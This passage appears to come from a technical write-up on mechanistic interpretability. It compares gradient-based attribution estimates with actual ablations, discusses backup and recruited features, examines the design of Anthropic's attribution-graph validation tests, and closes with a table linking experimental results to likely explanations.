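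Both tools assume that the output varies smoothly, and they leave the thresholds of sparse dictionaries to future work. The three-unit network shows what could go wrong. Its second derivative at baseline is zero, so the correction changes nothing and the score marks the estimate of −4 as perfectly reliable. The version with several steps does better, because it measures the slope again along the way:

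| Method | Estimated effect of ablating $A$ |
|---|---|
| Gradient at baseline | −4 |
| Gradient with one curvature correction | −4 |
| Curvature correction in five steps | −1.6 |
| Average of ten gradients | −0.8 |
| Actual ablation | −1 |

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) tests whether a few real interventions can correct the remaining estimates. Real interventions include the effects of recruited features, so the correction could help if the errors follow a pattern. It would help less if each component recruited different features. The paper also notes that accurate estimates for single components don't guarantee a faithful circuit when several components change together.

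For backups, the choice of gradient method seems to matter less than whether the gradients are also computed after the intervention. On GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues scored AtP\* at 0.67 and EAP-IG at 0.58 when they used only the intact model. Comparing AtP\* estimates from before and after the removal of the name movers raised the score to 0.94, as good as their own method. Because a backup has a gradient once it has responded, researchers can use gradients to rank recruited features with little compute, as long as they recompute them after the intervention.

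*Sparse Feature Circuits* found local gradients accurate for most sparse features outside the earliest parts of the model. But those tests patched one feature at a time, and they provide little evidence about whether gradients are accurate when steering at −5.

### What Anthropic's validation tests measured

Ameisen and colleagues published the largest checks of attribution graphs against real interventions, and how much these checks reveal about recruitment depends on their design. One check produced the correlation of 0.72 between graph influence and measured feature-to-feature effects. In the examples they plotted, few pairs of features had a strong predicted influence and no effect, or the reverse.

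That test can't score recruited features because it divides each change by the target's original activation, which is zero for them. Dividing instead by each feature's typical activation on natural text would include them, so the test would also cover recruitment.

The other check measures influence on the output. The team again ablated every feature on 20 prompts, this time over various ranges of layers, and measured the change in the model's output probabilities with KL divergence. The best predictor of this change was a feature's total influence on the output, counting every path in the graph. Its direct edges to the output were the next best predictor, and its activation alone was the worst.

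Unlike the feature-to-feature test, this one includes the effects of recruited features on the output, provided the patching range doesn't block them. But it measures only the combined effect of the ablation and the recruitment. If a recruited feature offsets most of an ablation, the output barely changes and the graph appears to have overestimated the ablated feature's effect. KL divergence also has no sign, so it can't show that an effect went in the wrong direction. Running the test twice, once normally and once with baseline-silent features held at zero, would show how much of the disagreement comes from recruitment. If the correlation rose in the second run, the graphs would be better descriptions of the baseline mechanism than the first run suggested.

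### Matching results to explanations

Different combinations of results point to different explanations. Some explanations overlap, because a backup often switches on when it is released from inhibition. In the table, "release from inhibition" therefore refers to features that promote a different output from the original one.

| Baseline activity and response to dose | Other results | Likeliest reading |
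|---|---|---|
| Silent, with a negative edge from the ablated feature; switches on before the steering factor reaches 0, at the predicted dose | Promotes a different output; natural prompts that lack the ablated feature also activate it | Release from inhibition |
| Silent; switches on as the original component weakens | Promotes the same output; holding it silent makes the ablation more damaging; fires in a similar role on natural inputs | Backup |
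| Active and working against the answer; weakens steadily from the smallest dose, with no kink | Freezing it at its baseline value removes the rebound in the logit | Standing opposition |
| Silent; switches on only at negative factors or unusually large injected values | The original model responds too, but so does it to matched random changes, or no natural input activates the feature in a fitting context | Artefact of the intervention |
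| Silent; switches on during iterative patching, sometimes even at a factor of 1 | The feature stays silent when the original model's MLPs generate the response, or subtracting its contribution there changes nothing | Artefact of the replacement model |
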